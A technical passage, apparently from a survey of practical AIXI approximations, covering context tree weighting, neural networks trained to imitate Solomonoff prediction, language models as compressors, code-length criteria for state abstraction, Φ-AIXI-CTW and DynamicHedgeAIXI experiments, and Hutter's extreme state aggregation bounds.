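Each step of Pac-Man takes 26 bits to record, and the trees were 96 bits deep, so the agent's predictions depended on fewer than four steps of history. Deeper trees would let it use more history, and computing time would grow only in proportion to the depth. But the agent would need far more experience, because each context has its own counts, which become useful only after the agent has encountered that context several times.

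Even a cause within the window can be too complicated for a tree. Suppose each bit is 1 exactly when the previous 20 bits contain an odd number of ones. A short program can compute this rule, so Solomonoff's predictor makes few errors on such a sequence. A tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 2^20 contexts, about a million, and what it learns in one context doesn't help it predict in another. The tree's starting weight is also about 2^(−1,000,000). Veness and colleagues therefore thought it unrealistic to expect their program to cope with real images or sound.

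They suggested letting the trees sort histories by any set of yes-or-no questions instead of by recent bits, such as whether the lamp at the start of the corridor was red. The efficient averaging still works. Yang-Zhao and colleagues developed this idea in Φ-AIXI-CTW, which adds a form of state abstraction. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) called it the best approximation of AIXI at the time, and extended it to let the agent receive new questions while it runs. AIQI-CTW, from 2026, keeps the context trees but drops the search.

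### Training networks on random programs

A neural network can learn to imitate a Bayesian mixture without listing any hypotheses. When coin tosses choose the programs for the toy machine from the discussion of Solomonoff's predictor, 8 out of every 11 output sequences that start with 0101 continue with a 0. A network can be trained on these sequences with the standard loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. After 0101, the average loss is lowest when the network gives 0 a probability of 8/11, as the mixture does. A perfectly trained network would therefore reproduce the mixture's predictions for every beginning. Its parameters stay fixed after training, and it adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols it has already read.

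Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, applied this to a universal machine. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and up to 256 symbols of output. They trained networks on about 64 million sequences. If a program stopped early, they left the missing symbols out of the loss so that the networks would learn the normalised prior. They proved that the distribution of such data approaches Solomonoff's prior as the limits on program length, running time and output grow.

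Most random programs print nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that sampling can favour some programs over others without losing universality, as long as the sampling distribution is computable, gives every finite string a positive probability, and gives the first n symbols of any sequence a probability that shrinks to zero as n grows. They also proved that the resulting prior is exactly the universal prior of some other universal machine. In the programming language they used, a better choice of distribution produced 137 times as many interesting programs. Choosing the training data therefore amounts to choosing the machine, so the old question of which machine is reasonable becomes a question about data.

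They compared five kinds of network in three sizes on three sources of data:

- **Random context trees.** Context tree weighting is the optimal predictor for this source, and the largest transformers and LSTMs matched it almost exactly. (A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, has access to all the symbols in its context at once. An LSTM reads them in order and carries a memory forward.)
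- **Fifteen algorithmic tasks**, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The largest transformer did best by a clear margin.
- **Random programs.** Larger networks had lower losses, and all of them beat a loose benchmark calculated from the programs that had produced the data. Longer programs were harder to predict.

Transformers trained only on random programs also predicted the algorithmic tasks better than uniform guessing, though the gain in accuracy was small. This suggests they had learned some generally useful patterns, but it is weak evidence of universality, which Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee. The match with context tree weighting is stronger evidence, though for a much narrower class of sources.

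The transformers failed badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those they had trained on, while the LSTMs did better. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the cause may be how these transformers encoded positions, because their training included no positions beyond 256. Context tree weighting does not have this problem. A network can therefore match the ideal predictor at the lengths it trained on without having learned a method that works on longer sequences.

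### Language models as universal predictors

Language models are trained with the same loss, but on human writing and code instead of the output of random programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues for the interpretation in its title. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) more cautiously regard a large, varied body of text as output from a biased but "approximately universal" collection of programs, and a model trained on it as an approximate mixture over those programs. Human data are also weighted towards tasks people care about, which is rarely true of the output of random programs.

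Compression can test this view, because a predictor that assigns probability p to a symbol can encode it in about −log₂ p bits. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text, to compress other kinds of data. It reduced image patches to 48.0 per cent of their original size and speech to 21.0 per cent, compared with 61.7 per cent for PNG, a specialised image format, and 30.3 per cent for FLAC, a specialised audio format. The model's parameters were fixed, so it must have picked up the regularities of images and sound from the context.

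However, these figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the data to be compressed came to only one gigabyte. Kolmogorov complexity counts the whole program, and by that standard the model does far worse than PNG. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) tried much smaller networks. Networks of up to 20 million parameters could beat standard compressors even when their own size counted, but only on kinds of data they had been trained on. The team concludes that the ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data appears somewhere between this size and billions of parameters, though the choice of training data may also matter.

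Other evidence shows that language models depart from Bayesian prediction. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's forecast should stay the same on average as it draws further data from its own predictions. Fabian Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this condition in leading models. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, which real models don't reach. The violations are therefore consistent with the theory, but the theory alone cannot show how any particular model will behave.

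*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that the training loss does not introduce a mixture over programs. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments, the program generator supplied the algorithmic structure, and in a language model the selection of training data supplies much of it. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because a low loss shows only that a model is close to the mixture of sources behind its data. Showing that this mixture is universal would require a further argument. Sterkenburg is also sceptical that Solomonoff's theory will explain why neural networks generalise. Some researchers hope it will, because randomly chosen network parameters tend to produce simple functions. But a bias towards simplicity helps only if the data are simple in the same sense, and the theory does not show that they are.

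Genewein and colleagues note that a transformer with a fixed context window is not universal, meaning that it cannot represent every program. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* says that whether language models are universal is hotly debated, and that it depends on whether the model has tools or external memory.

Even a model very close to a universal mixture could predict badly on sources to which the mixture gives little weight. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* proves that if a predictor's total expected loss is within η bits of the mixture's, its extra squared error, averaged over sources by their weights, is at most 0.7η. But for a single source of weight w, the extra error can be of the order of η/w.

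The proof constructs a predictor that copies the mixture except after one unlikely beginning, where it guesses at random for a while. If the beginning has probability 2^(−20) and η is 0.01, the predictor can guess for about 10,000 bits. On a deterministic sequence with a weight of about 2^(−20), the probabilities given to wrong bits add up to at most 14 for the exact mixture and more than 5,000 for the altered predictor. A model can therefore score well on a broad collection of tests and still fail on a rare task that the ideal predictor would learn quickly.

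Designers can reduce this risk by adding examples of the rare tasks to the training data. If a group of tasks makes up a share λ of the data, the extra error averaged over that group is of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the tasks were before. For a share of one tenth and the same η, the second term falls to 0.1. The result also supports Grau-Moya and colleagues' proposal to mix the output of random programs with human data.

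Networks can learn to imitate planning as well as prediction. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million chess games, each labelled with a value calculated by the chess program Stockfish 16. The network played strongly without searching during play, even in positions it had never seen, but it was weaker than Stockfish. The method still depended on an existing planner, because Stockfish had to search when it labelled the training data.

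## From histories to states: choosing an abstraction by code length

Even if prediction and planning took less computation, AIXI's history would still grow at every step and never repeat. An agent that works out the best action after one history of 1,000 steps will never need that answer again. AIXI carries knowledge from one history to the next only through the programs in its mixture, and it has to redo its whole calculation for each new history. Majeed objects that the policy such an agent learns is no longer valid one step later.

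Majeed lists four conditions for a practical general agent: designers can specify what they want, small disturbances don't derail the agent, people can monitor and control it, and it is scalable. He sets the first three aside by assuming the reward hypothesis and a strict separation between agent and environment. By scalable, he means that the agent gets gradually better with more memory and computing power, and gradually worse with less.

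Majeed argues for abstraction by observing that people never face the same situation twice, yet still manage long and complicated tasks. A driver planning a route ignores the colour of other cars and thinks about roads and turns instead of movements of the steering wheel. Majeed argues that a general agent also needs to discard details that don't matter to its task. A small machine could then use a coarser abstraction than a supercomputer. This is a good argument that a suitable abstraction would help, but it leaves open how an agent could find one from its own experience.

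### When a map loses nothing

An abstraction map φ assigns each history h to a state s = φ(h) from a finite set. The agent acts the same way after all histories that share a state.

In the corridor with the lamp, suppose the agent returns to the lamp after opening a door, and the lamp then glows in a new random colour. A hundred walks can produce about 10^60 different histories. But a map that keeps only the agent's position and the lamp's latest colour needs eight states, one for each combination of four positions (the lamp, two points along the way and the doors) and two colours.

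The environment and the map together determine how likely each next state and reward is. This is the induced process:

μ_φ(s′, r′ | h, a) = Σₑ′ μ(e′ | h, a),  over all percepts e′ that contain reward r′ and give φ(hae′) = s′

The left-hand side still depends on the whole history. The induced process is an MDP if all histories mapped to the same state give the same probabilities. The eight-state map of the corridor meets this condition. A map that keeps only the position does not, because the left door gives a reward after only some of the histories that end at the doors.

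*Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) gives examples of maps that at least approximately satisfy the condition. For moving bodies in classical physics, two successive positions are enough, since they also give the velocity. In a trial of several drugs, the agent needs only the number of successes and failures for each drug, not their order.

Hutter proved in 2014 that when the induced process is an MDP, the optimal values of this small MDP equal those of the original environment after every history, and its optimal policy is also optimal in the original environment. To see why, write q*(s, a) and v*(s) for the optimal values in the small MDP, and let δ be the largest difference between q*(φ(h), a) and Q*(h, a) over all histories and actions.

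1. If two lists of action-values differ by at most δ in every entry, their largest entries also differ by at most δ. So v*(φ(h)) and V*(h) are never more than δ apart.
2. The Bellman equation for Q*(h, a) multiplies the value of the next history by γ. Replacing V*(hae′) with v*(φ(hae′)) therefore changes the result by at most γδ.
3. After this replacement, a percept matters only through the reward and the next state it leads to. Adding up the percepts that lead to the same reward and state turns the equation into the Bellman equation of the small MDP, which gives q*(φ(h), a).

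So Q*(h, a) and q*(φ(h), a) differ by at most γδ for every h and a. But δ is the largest difference, so δ is at most γδ. Since γ is below 1, δ must be 0. For example, when γ is 0.9, all values lie between 0 and 10, so no difference exceeds 10. Each application of the argument multiplies this bound by 0.9, giving 9, then 8.1, and so on toward zero.

Hutter does not present this result as surprising, since researchers had long known how to group the states of a known MDP and he extended the idea to histories. In the same paper, he shows that the MDP condition is stricter than necessary, because some maps lead to good policies even though their states are not Markov.

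An agent in an unknown world cannot check the condition, since that would require knowing μ. It also cannot judge a map by solving the small problem, because the Bellman equations have a solution for every map, including one that puts all histories into a single state. It needs a score it can calculate from its own past.

### Scoring a map by code length

Hutter's score measures how briefly one could write down what happened, in terms of the states that the map produces. Take a sequence of n symbols of m kinds, drawn independently with unknown frequencies. A good code for it has a length of about

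CL = n · H + ((m − 1)/2) · log₂ n bits

where H is the entropy of the observed frequencies, the average number of bits per symbol for a coder who knows them. The second term is the price of writing down the frequencies themselves. Only m − 1 of them are needed, since they add up to 1, and each takes about half of log₂ n bits, because n samples can't determine a frequency more precisely than that. A hundred coin tosses with 90 heads take 47 bits for the tosses and 3 for the frequency, so 50 in all instead of 100.

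In an MDP, the states that follow a given state and action are independent draws from one distribution. The code can therefore treat each combination of state and action as a separate sequence and add up the lengths. It handles the rewards in the same way, with a separate sequence for each combination of state, action and next state. The total score is

Cost(φ) = CL(states | actions) + CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(φ)

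and the agent looks for the map with the lowest cost. The last term is the length of a description of φ, which favours the simpler of two maps that fit equally well. An earlier version, which Hutter (2008) presented in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, did not include it.

The actions add nothing to the code length, because the agent chooses them. Observations count only through the states. Hutter leaves them out otherwise because the agent's goal is reward, and observations matter only indirectly. He also points out that the task determines which details of an image matter. Small differences between two images don't matter to a driver, but a buyer of paintings has to tell an original from a copy.

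Reducing one of the first two terms tends to increase the other. With a single state, the state sequence takes no bits to encode, but the rewards look random and take many. With very many states, the rewards are easy to predict, but the agent has seen each state too rarely to know what follows it.

A machine has one button, which gives rewards of 0 and 1 in turn. Each percept also shows the result of a coin toss that affects nothing. The table gives the code lengths after 64 presses, excluding the description of the map. It uses Hutter's simpler variant, in which a reward depends only on the state just reached.

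| What the map keeps | States | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| The latest reward | 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| The number of presses, counted in fours | 4 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| The latest reward and the latest coin toss | 4 | 88 | 8 | 96 |

With one state, the 64 rewards look like tosses of a fair coin and take 64 bits, plus 3 for their frequency. With two states, each occurs 32 times and always has the same successor and reward, so the entropies are zero and only the frequencies need bits, 2.5 for each of four sequences. Counting presses in fours predicts the rewards equally well but requires twelve frequencies for the states instead of two. The map that includes the coin has the longest code, since its code must include 64 random tosses that predict nothing. Even after 16 presses, the two-state map needs only 6 bits, against 18 for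 the single state and 16 for the count.

In Hutter's example, the observations are fair coin tosses, 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the latest one. For 1,000 steps, his formulas give a code length of about 2,015 bits for a map that keeps no observations, 2,036 for one that keeps one observation, 1,096 for two and 1,279 for three. The criterion selects the right map, since two observations determine the reward exactly. Keeping one observation gives a slightly longer code than keeping none, even though it halves the uncertainty about the reward. It shortens the code for the rewards by 1,000 bits, but encoding the observation adds 1,000 bits.

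### Where the criterion misleads

The same accounting leads the criterion to exclude the colour of the lamp in the corridor. Suppose the agent opens doors at random while it explores. If the map omits the colour, encoding the reward takes one bit per walk. Including the colour makes the reward certain and saves that bit, but encoding the colour takes one bit per walk too. The map with the colour also has more states and frequencies to encode, so its total code is longer and the criterion rejects it. The agent then opens the rewarding door only half the time.

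Rare rewards make the problem worse. Yang-Zhao and colleagues give an example with two possible observations, where the observation changes with probability 0.1 at each step. After a change, there is a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise there is never a reward. A two-state map that records whether the observation has just changed captures all the available information about the reward. Coding its states takes 0.47 bits per step, and coding the rewards takes 0.05. With a single state, the states take no bits and the rewards take 0.08, because predicting "no reward" is right 99% of the time. The criterion therefore selects the single-state map, at 0.08 bits per step against 0.52, even though it carries no information about when rewards are more likely. The mistake does no harm in this example because the agent's actions have no effect, but the criterion would compare code lengths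 in the same way if they did.

Hutter had noticed in 2009 that including the states in the code length would penalise large maps too heavily, since only the rewards matter. He proposed adding up the probabilities of all the state sequences that could have produced the observed rewards, so that only the rewards need a code. With m states and n steps, the calculation takes about m²n operations. He left open whether this was the right criterion, and the corridor example suggests that it isn't. Averaging over the lamp's possible colours makes each reward uncertain again, so coding the rewards takes one bit per walk and the larger map still gains nothing from its additional states.

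A simpler repair gives the state code less weight. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) multiply the state code's length by 0.1 and the reward code's by 0.9. In the corridor, the weighted total is then about 0.1 per walk for the map with the lamp's colour and 0.9 for the map without it, so the method keeps the colour. But in the example with rare rewards, the single state still has the lower total, 0.073 against 0.089. The state code's weight would have to be below about 0.067 to reverse that choice, and lower still if rewards were even rarer.

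Yang-Zhao and colleagues remove the state code and keep only the codes for the rewards and the map. They regard the state code as a way of keeping the MDP easy to learn, with no direct connection to long-term reward, but it can also preserve details the agent needs to earn later rewards. Suppose an agent needs a coin to buy a key, and a door gives a reward to an agent that has the key. Whether the agent has the key predicts every reward, but whether it has a coin predicts none directly, so a criterion based only on rewards doesn't favour including the coin in the state. Without the coin in the state, buying a key seems to succeed at random, and the agent can't see why it should pick up a coin. The state code would favour including the coin, because knowing whether the agent has one makes the next state predictable. No fixed weight suits both this case and the one with rare rewards, because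 the criterion measures how hard a detail is to predict, which is only loosely related to how much it matters for future reward.

### Searching for a map

Once each map has a score, finding a good one is an optimisation problem. Hutter's 2009 algorithm repeatedly changes the current map by splitting one state into several or merging several into one. It keeps any change that shortens the code. It also accepts a change that lengthens the code by c bits with probability 2^(−c), so a map that is three bits worse has a one in eight chance of being accepted. Without such steps, the search would get stuck at the first map that no single change improves.

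His simplest maps use the most recent observations as the state, and the number they use depends on what those observations were. For example, the states might be 0, 01, 011 and 111. Splitting a state means looking one observation further back.

Once it has a map, the agent estimates the probabilities of the small MDP by counting. To make the agent explore, Hutter adds an imaginary state with a very high reward and pretends that every action has led there once. After the agent has really tried an action nine times in some state, the estimated chance of reaching the imaginary state is 1 in 10, and after 99 tries it is 1 in 100. Actions the agent has rarely tried therefore look attractive, and become less so as it tries them more.

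Nguyen and colleagues carried out the first tests. Their maps are trees that sort histories by recent actions and observations. The number of possible trees grows extremely fast as they look further back. With two actions and two observations, there are 5 trees that look back up to one step, 677 that look back up to two and about 2 × 10^11 that look back up to three.

The program uses only trees in which the current state, the next action and the next observation together determine the next state. A tree with the states 0, 001, 101 and 11 fails this requirement. If the agent is in state 0 and then observes a 1, the last two observations are 01, so the next state could be either 001 or 101. When a split creates such an ambiguity, the program splits other states until the ambiguity is gone.

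To search more widely, the program runs ten searches at once. Some accept almost any change, while others accept few bad changes and refine the trees they have. From time to time two searches swap trees, so a promising tree moves to a more careful search. Nguyen and colleagues also cut the code length counted for frequencies to a tenth, because with little data it could outweigh everything else and make a good map score poorly.

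In each test the agent first took 5,000 random actions. It then searched for a map, solved the resulting MDP and continued with Q-learning. After each step, Q-learning corrects the estimated value of the action taken, using the reward received and the estimated value of the next state. Nguyen and colleagues compared the agent with MC-AIXI-CTW, U-Tree and Active-LZ on four of the games Veness and colleagues had used. At intervals they switched off learning and exploration, measured the mean reward over 5,000 actions, and averaged the results over ten runs.

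| Task | States in the map | Against MC-AIXI-CTW | Against U-Tree and Active-LZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 34 | Both optimal after 5,000 steps | U-Tree also optimal; Active-LZ still not after 50,000 |
| Tiger | 39 | Equal from 10,000 steps | U-Tree much slower; Active-LZ far worse |
| Cheese maze | 43 | Slightly worse at 5,000 steps, equal from 10,000 | Better than both |
| Kuhn poker | 89 | About equal | Both rivals lost money |

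The maps can have more states than the game has positions. The grid has only 16 squares, but they all look alike, so the agent has to work out where it is from its recent moves. In the cheese maze, the agent sees only which sides of its cell have walls. The map first separates the six possible views, then uses the last move and the previous view to distinguish cells that look the same.

The program finished in minutes, while MC-AIXI-CTW took hours. After the search, it makes one small correction per step, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW updates its whole mixture and samples hundreds or thousands of futures. On these games, a single well-chosen map was as good as a mixture over all trees and took a small fraction of the computation.

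The games suit the method, however, because they all need only a short memory and are so small that 5,000 random actions reveal nearly everything that can happen. In a game where only skilled play leads to the important situations, the first map would omit them. The program can collect more experience and search again, but the experiments used a single round. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW is more principled. Its mixture keeps some weight on every tree, so it can recover when new evidence counts against the tree with the most weight, while an agent with one map has to notice that the map is wrong.

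### Logical questions and an epidemic

Trees of recent observations can't express a state such as "more than a tenth of the population is infected". Φ-AIXI-CTW, the agent of Yang-Zhao and colleagues, instead describes states by predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the whole history. The designer writes the predicates in a formal logic, and a state is the list of answers to a chosen set of them.

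The test game Jackpot shows what this adds. At each step, the agent bets or passes. On steps whose number is a multiple of certain secret numbers, a bet wins 1 with probability 0.7, and on all other steps it loses 1 with probability 0.7. The observation is always the same, so it doesn't help. A predicate that asks whether the number of steps so far is a multiple of 3 captures part of the rule directly.

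The agent first discards most of the predicates. It then uses a version of context tree weighting to average over all the trees it can build from the rest, and plans its actions with ρUCT.

The first stage looks for predicates that help to predict rewards. For each possible reward, it marks the combinations of state and action in which that reward is unusually likely compared with the others. Each reward has its own threshold, so rare but important rewards aren't overlooked among common ones. The program then writes the rule for these marks as a decision diagram, a branching series of questions, and deletes every question whose answer never changes the outcome. If the rule is "the first and third answers are both yes", it deletes the second question.

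The order of the predicates affects which ones drop out, so the program repeats the procedure on many small random sets of them. It keeps the predicates that survive in most of the sets that contain them.

The main experiment was an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links, built from records of who emailed whom. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and has one of three levels of immunity, so the network has more than 10^1,200 possible states. The agent sees only test results, and many people go untested.

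At each step, the agent can do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the population, or quarantine between a fifth and all of it. Quarantine starts with the people who connect the most others and cuts their links for one step, while vaccination has a lasting effect. The agent loses 1 unit of reward for each person quarantined and 0.5 for each person vaccinated. It also loses reward for every positive test, and earns 2 per person in the network for ending the epidemic.

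Yang-Zhao and colleagues generated 1,489 predicates about features such as the infection rate in different parts of the network, its recent change, and how often the agent had taken each action. The first stage kept between 23 and 34 of them. In two experiments with a high penalty for infections, the agent learned different and sensible policies. With a weak vaccine, it quarantined people almost all the time and ended the epidemic quickly. When the vaccine was strong, it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine only at certain moments.

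U-Tree and a similar program, PARSS-DT, had access to the same predicates but did not improve at all. Both add one predicate at a time, which fails when several predicates are useful only in combination. A random forest, a standard method for selecting features, chose 30 predicates, and the agent could not learn with those either. The random forest comparison is the best evidence for the new selection method because the rest of the agent was identical.

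The method kept some predicates about particular sequences of past actions that seem to have been useless. The program drew 500 random sets of eight, so each of the 1,489 predicates appeared in fewer than three sets on average, and some may have been kept by chance. The agent also never learned that vaccinating someone more than twice has no further effect. Yang-Zhao and colleagues point out that no combination of the available predicates could express this, so more experience wouldn't have helped. The method could only choose among abstractions built from components that people had written.

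### Adding knowledge while the agent runs

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* addresses this limit by letting a person supply new predicates during the agent's life. Each batch of predicates produces a new model of the kind used in Φ-AIXI-CTW, and the agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, maintains a mixture over its current models. It updates the mixture weights in the usual Bayesian way, but scores each model only on how well it predicts rewards.

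A new model has no record of predictions, so the agent needs another way to set its weight. DynamicHedgeAIXI gives it the weight it would have if it had made the same predictions as the mixture until then. Suppose two models began with equal weights, and one assigned the past rewards a total probability of 0.02 and the other 0.002. The mixture assigned them the average, 0.011, so the new model enters with a weight of 0.011, a third of the new total. In general, if no model has left, a model added to a set of N starts with a share of 1/(N + 1). If it predicts better than the others, it can therefore quickly come to dominate the mixture, however long they have been running.

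The agent chooses the action with the highest average value across its models. Each model calculates this value on the assumption that the agent will afterwards follow the model's own policy. This is cheaper than AIXI's planning, but it gives the agent no reason to test which model is right. In the earlier example with actions L and R, the average values with m steps left are 0.6m − 0.1 for L and 0.6m − 0.4 for R, if each model's policy is optimal for that model. The agent therefore never tries R, while AIXI tries it whenever more than four steps remain. (In practice each model is itself a mixture, so the agent can still plan to learn within a model.)

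The paper proves a bound on how much the agent's predicted values differ from those of the best sequence of models, which may switch to newly arrived models. With k switches, a planning horizon of H steps, rewards of at most 1 and N models, the expected squared differences sum to at most 4kH³ ln N. For 10 switches, a horizon of 10 and 20 models, this is about 120,000, so the bound guarantees an average expected squared difference below 1 only after about 120,000 steps. The theorem assumes that the models in the sequence generate the agent's history. It compares predictions of value, so it doesn't show that the agent's actions are close to optimal.

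In the experiments, a program took the place of the human expert. Every 4,000 steps it replaced the lowest-weighted model with a new one trained on the latest 4,000 steps. At first, 5 per cent of a new model's predicates came from a set of informative ones, and this share rose by 5 percentage points with each replacement. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against the biased opponent, a small taxi game in which the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, and the epidemic.

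Over five runs, DynamicHedgeAIXI did much better than U-Tree and PARSS-DT in the taxi game and the epidemic. In rock-paper-scissors, which needs only two predicates, U-Tree was steadier, though DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually reached optimal play. A version in which each new model inherited the weight of the one it replaced learned more slowly, especially in the taxi game, because the inherited weight reflected the old model's poor record.

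The simulated expert supplied better predicates on a fixed schedule, which made the task easier. Real experts may not know which questions matter, and their later suggestions may be worse than their earlier ones. The researchers acknowledge that their method places a "huge burden of learning" on the human expert. They suggest that a program could propose the predicates and Φ-AIXI-CTW's selection method could filter them in small batches.

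## Extreme state aggregation: few states without the Markov property

Methods based on code length look for states that predict both the next state and the reward. An agent can often act well using states that predict less. Hutter's 2014 paper, *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, shows that two histories may share a state whenever their optimal action-values are close, even if what happens after them is very different.

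The corridor with the lamp, which needed eight states to be Markov, is a simple case. The lamp's colour affects the agent's choice only at the doors. On the way there, walking on has the same value after a red lamp as after a green one. A map can therefore merge the red and green cases until the agent reaches the doors, then separate them using the colour recorded in the history. This leaves five states: the lamp, the two points along the way, the doors after a red lamp and the doors after a green lamp.

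These five states do not form an MDP. The lamp's colour determines whether the agent goes from the last point before the doors to the "red" doors or the "green" doors, but the state at that point doesn't include the colour. An agent that plans with these states still finds the best policy, for reasons that Hutter's theorem makes precise.

### Building the surrogate MDP

Standard planning methods need one set of probabilities for each state and action. When histories in the same state lead to different probabilities, Hutter averages them. The weights come from a dispersion distribution B(h | s, a), which spreads a total weight of 1 over the histories in state s, separately for each action a. The construction has three steps:

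1. For a state s and an action a, take all histories h with φ(h) = s, and give each one the weight B(h | s, a). All other histories get weight zero.
2. For each of these histories, find the probability μ_φ(s′, r′ | h, a) that the induced process moves to state s′ with reward r′.
3. Average these probabilities, using the weights:

p(s′, r′ | s, a) = Σₕ B(h | s, a) μ_φ(s′, r′ | h, a)

The result p is the surrogate MDP, which is Markov by construction because p depends only on the state and the action. In the five-state corridor, if B gives 70 per cent of the weight at the last point to histories with a red lamp, the surrogate moves from there to the red doors with probability 0.7. This probability is wrong after every history, since the true probability is always 0 or 1.

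B is unusual because it is a single distribution over histories of all lengths, so the weights of ten-step and thousand-step histories count toward the same total. Majeed interprets B(h | s, a) as the belief that h is the actual history, held by someone who knows only the current state and action. In practice, the weights come from the agent's behaviour while it gathers data.

The weights depend on the action because an agent's choices usually depend on its history. With a poor map, this dependence can make the surrogate seriously misleading. Suppose a map keeps only the position in the corridor, and the data come from an agent that remembered the lamp and always opened the rewarding door. That agent went left only after a red lamp and right only after a green one, so the surrogate gives a reward of 1 for both doors. With γ = 0.9, the surrogate's value for arriving at the doors is 2.91, but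 a policy that always goes left is worth about 1.45 there, averaged over the two colours. The surrogate treats the choice of door as evidence about the lamp, which is the same mistake the blindfolded walker made.

If the induced process is an MDP, all histories in the same state give the same probabilities, so the weights make no difference. The surrogate is then the exact reduction from the previous section.

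### Why close action-values are enough

Suppose that, for every action a, the values Q*(h, a) of any two histories in the same state differ by at most ε. Hutter proves two bounds that hold for every environment and every choice of B. Here q* and v* are the optimal values in the surrogate.

- **Values.** q*(φ(h), a) differs from Q*(h, a) by at most ε/(1 − γ), and v*(φ(h)) differs from V*(h) by at most the same amount.
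- **Policy.** An agent that always takes the surrogate's best action for its current state loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² compared with the optimal policy.

The proof of the first bound extends the argument for exact reductions. Let δ be the largest difference between q*(φ(h), a) and Q*(h, a).

1. As in the exact case, v*(φ(h)) and V*(h) also differ by at most δ.
2. Take the Bellman equation for Q*(h, a) and average it over the histories in state s, with the weights B(h | s, a). Replacing the later values V* with v* changes the result by at most γδ. After this replacement, the averaged equation is the Bellman equation of the surrogate. So q*(s, a) is within γδ of the weighted average of Q*(h, a).
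3. The values in this average differ from one another by at most ε, so the average is within ε of each of them.

Together, these steps show that δ is at most γδ + ε, and therefore at most ε/(1 − γ).

The policy bound follows from the value bound. The surrogate's value may be too low by ε/(1 − γ) for the best action and too high by the same amount for a worse one, so the agent may choose an action that is worse by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). It can make such a mistake at every step. The discounted sum of these losses is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest loss, which gives a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)².

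When γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the surrogate's values are within 0.1 of the true ones, and its policy loses at most 2 out of a greatest possible value of 10. When γ is 0.99, the same ε gives a policy bound of 200, which guarantees nothing because the greatest possible value is 100, so a more patient agent needs a much finer grouping to get a useful bound.

By step 3, the choice of B doesn't matter. Different weights produce surrogates with different probabilities, but if the values being averaged are nearly equal, so are all their weighted averages. Under the position-only map of the corridor, the values aren't nearly equal. At the doors, the value of going left is 1 higher after a red lamp than after a green one, so ε is at least 1 and the bounds are useless.

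### Four observations, two states

Hutter illustrates the theorem with a world of four observations, 00, 01, 10 and 11, in which the agent's actions have no effect. The map keeps only the last digit. The table gives the rewards and values for γ = 0.9.

| Observation | State | Reward on leaving it | Probability that the next state is 0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.24 | 1/2 | 4.74 |
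| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| 01 | 1 | 0.76 | 1/2 | 5.26 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.26 |

State 0 contains the observations 00 and 10. After 10 the next state is always 1, but after 00 it is 0 half the time. Older theories of aggregation required grouped states to have the same rewards and transition probabilities, a condition called bisimulation, so they would not group 00 with 10.

Their values are nevertheless equal. Observation 10 gives 0.24 less reward than 00, but it always leads to state 1, whose value is 0.53 higher than that of state 0. Observation 00 leads to state 1 only half the time, so the discounted future value is higher after 10 by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.53, or about 0.24, which exactly cancels the lower reward. Hutter chose the rewards so that this happens for every γ, with values of γ/(1 − γ²) in state 0 and 1/(1 − γ²) in state 1.

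If B weights the observations in each state equally, the surrogate gives state 0 an average reward of 0.12 and a 1/4 probability of staying there. The value of state 0 is then 0.12 + 0.9 × (0.25 × 4.74 + 0.75 × 5.26), which is 4.74. If B gives all the weight to 10 and 11, the surrogate alternates between the two states, with rewards of 0 and 1, and the value of state 0 is again 4.74. Both surrogates give the right values, although neither describes the real process.

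Majeed and Hutter (2018) use a grid in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* to show that many worlds can share the same action-values. From one cell, moving up leads to a cell worth 3.74 and moving down leads to one worth 3.01. If the two moves swapped destinations, the reward for "up" rose by 0.73γ and the reward for "down" fell by the same amount, both action-values would stay the same. The cell could therefore still share a state with its mirror image across the grid's diagonal, where the moves work normally, although a model of the next step would have to treat the two cells differently. Infinitely many combinations of rewards and probabilities give the same action-values, because each action-value constrains them with only one equation.

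In this grid, the map must also match each move with its mirror image. The same paper extends Hutter's theorem to maps that group actions as well as histories. The bounds double to 2ε/(1 − γ) for the values and 4ε/(1 − γ)² for the policy.

Rewards and later values probably seldom cancel exactly outside designed examples. The corridor example gives a more realistic reason to expect that fewer states will suffice, because a detail often matters later but not yet.

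### A bound for every environment

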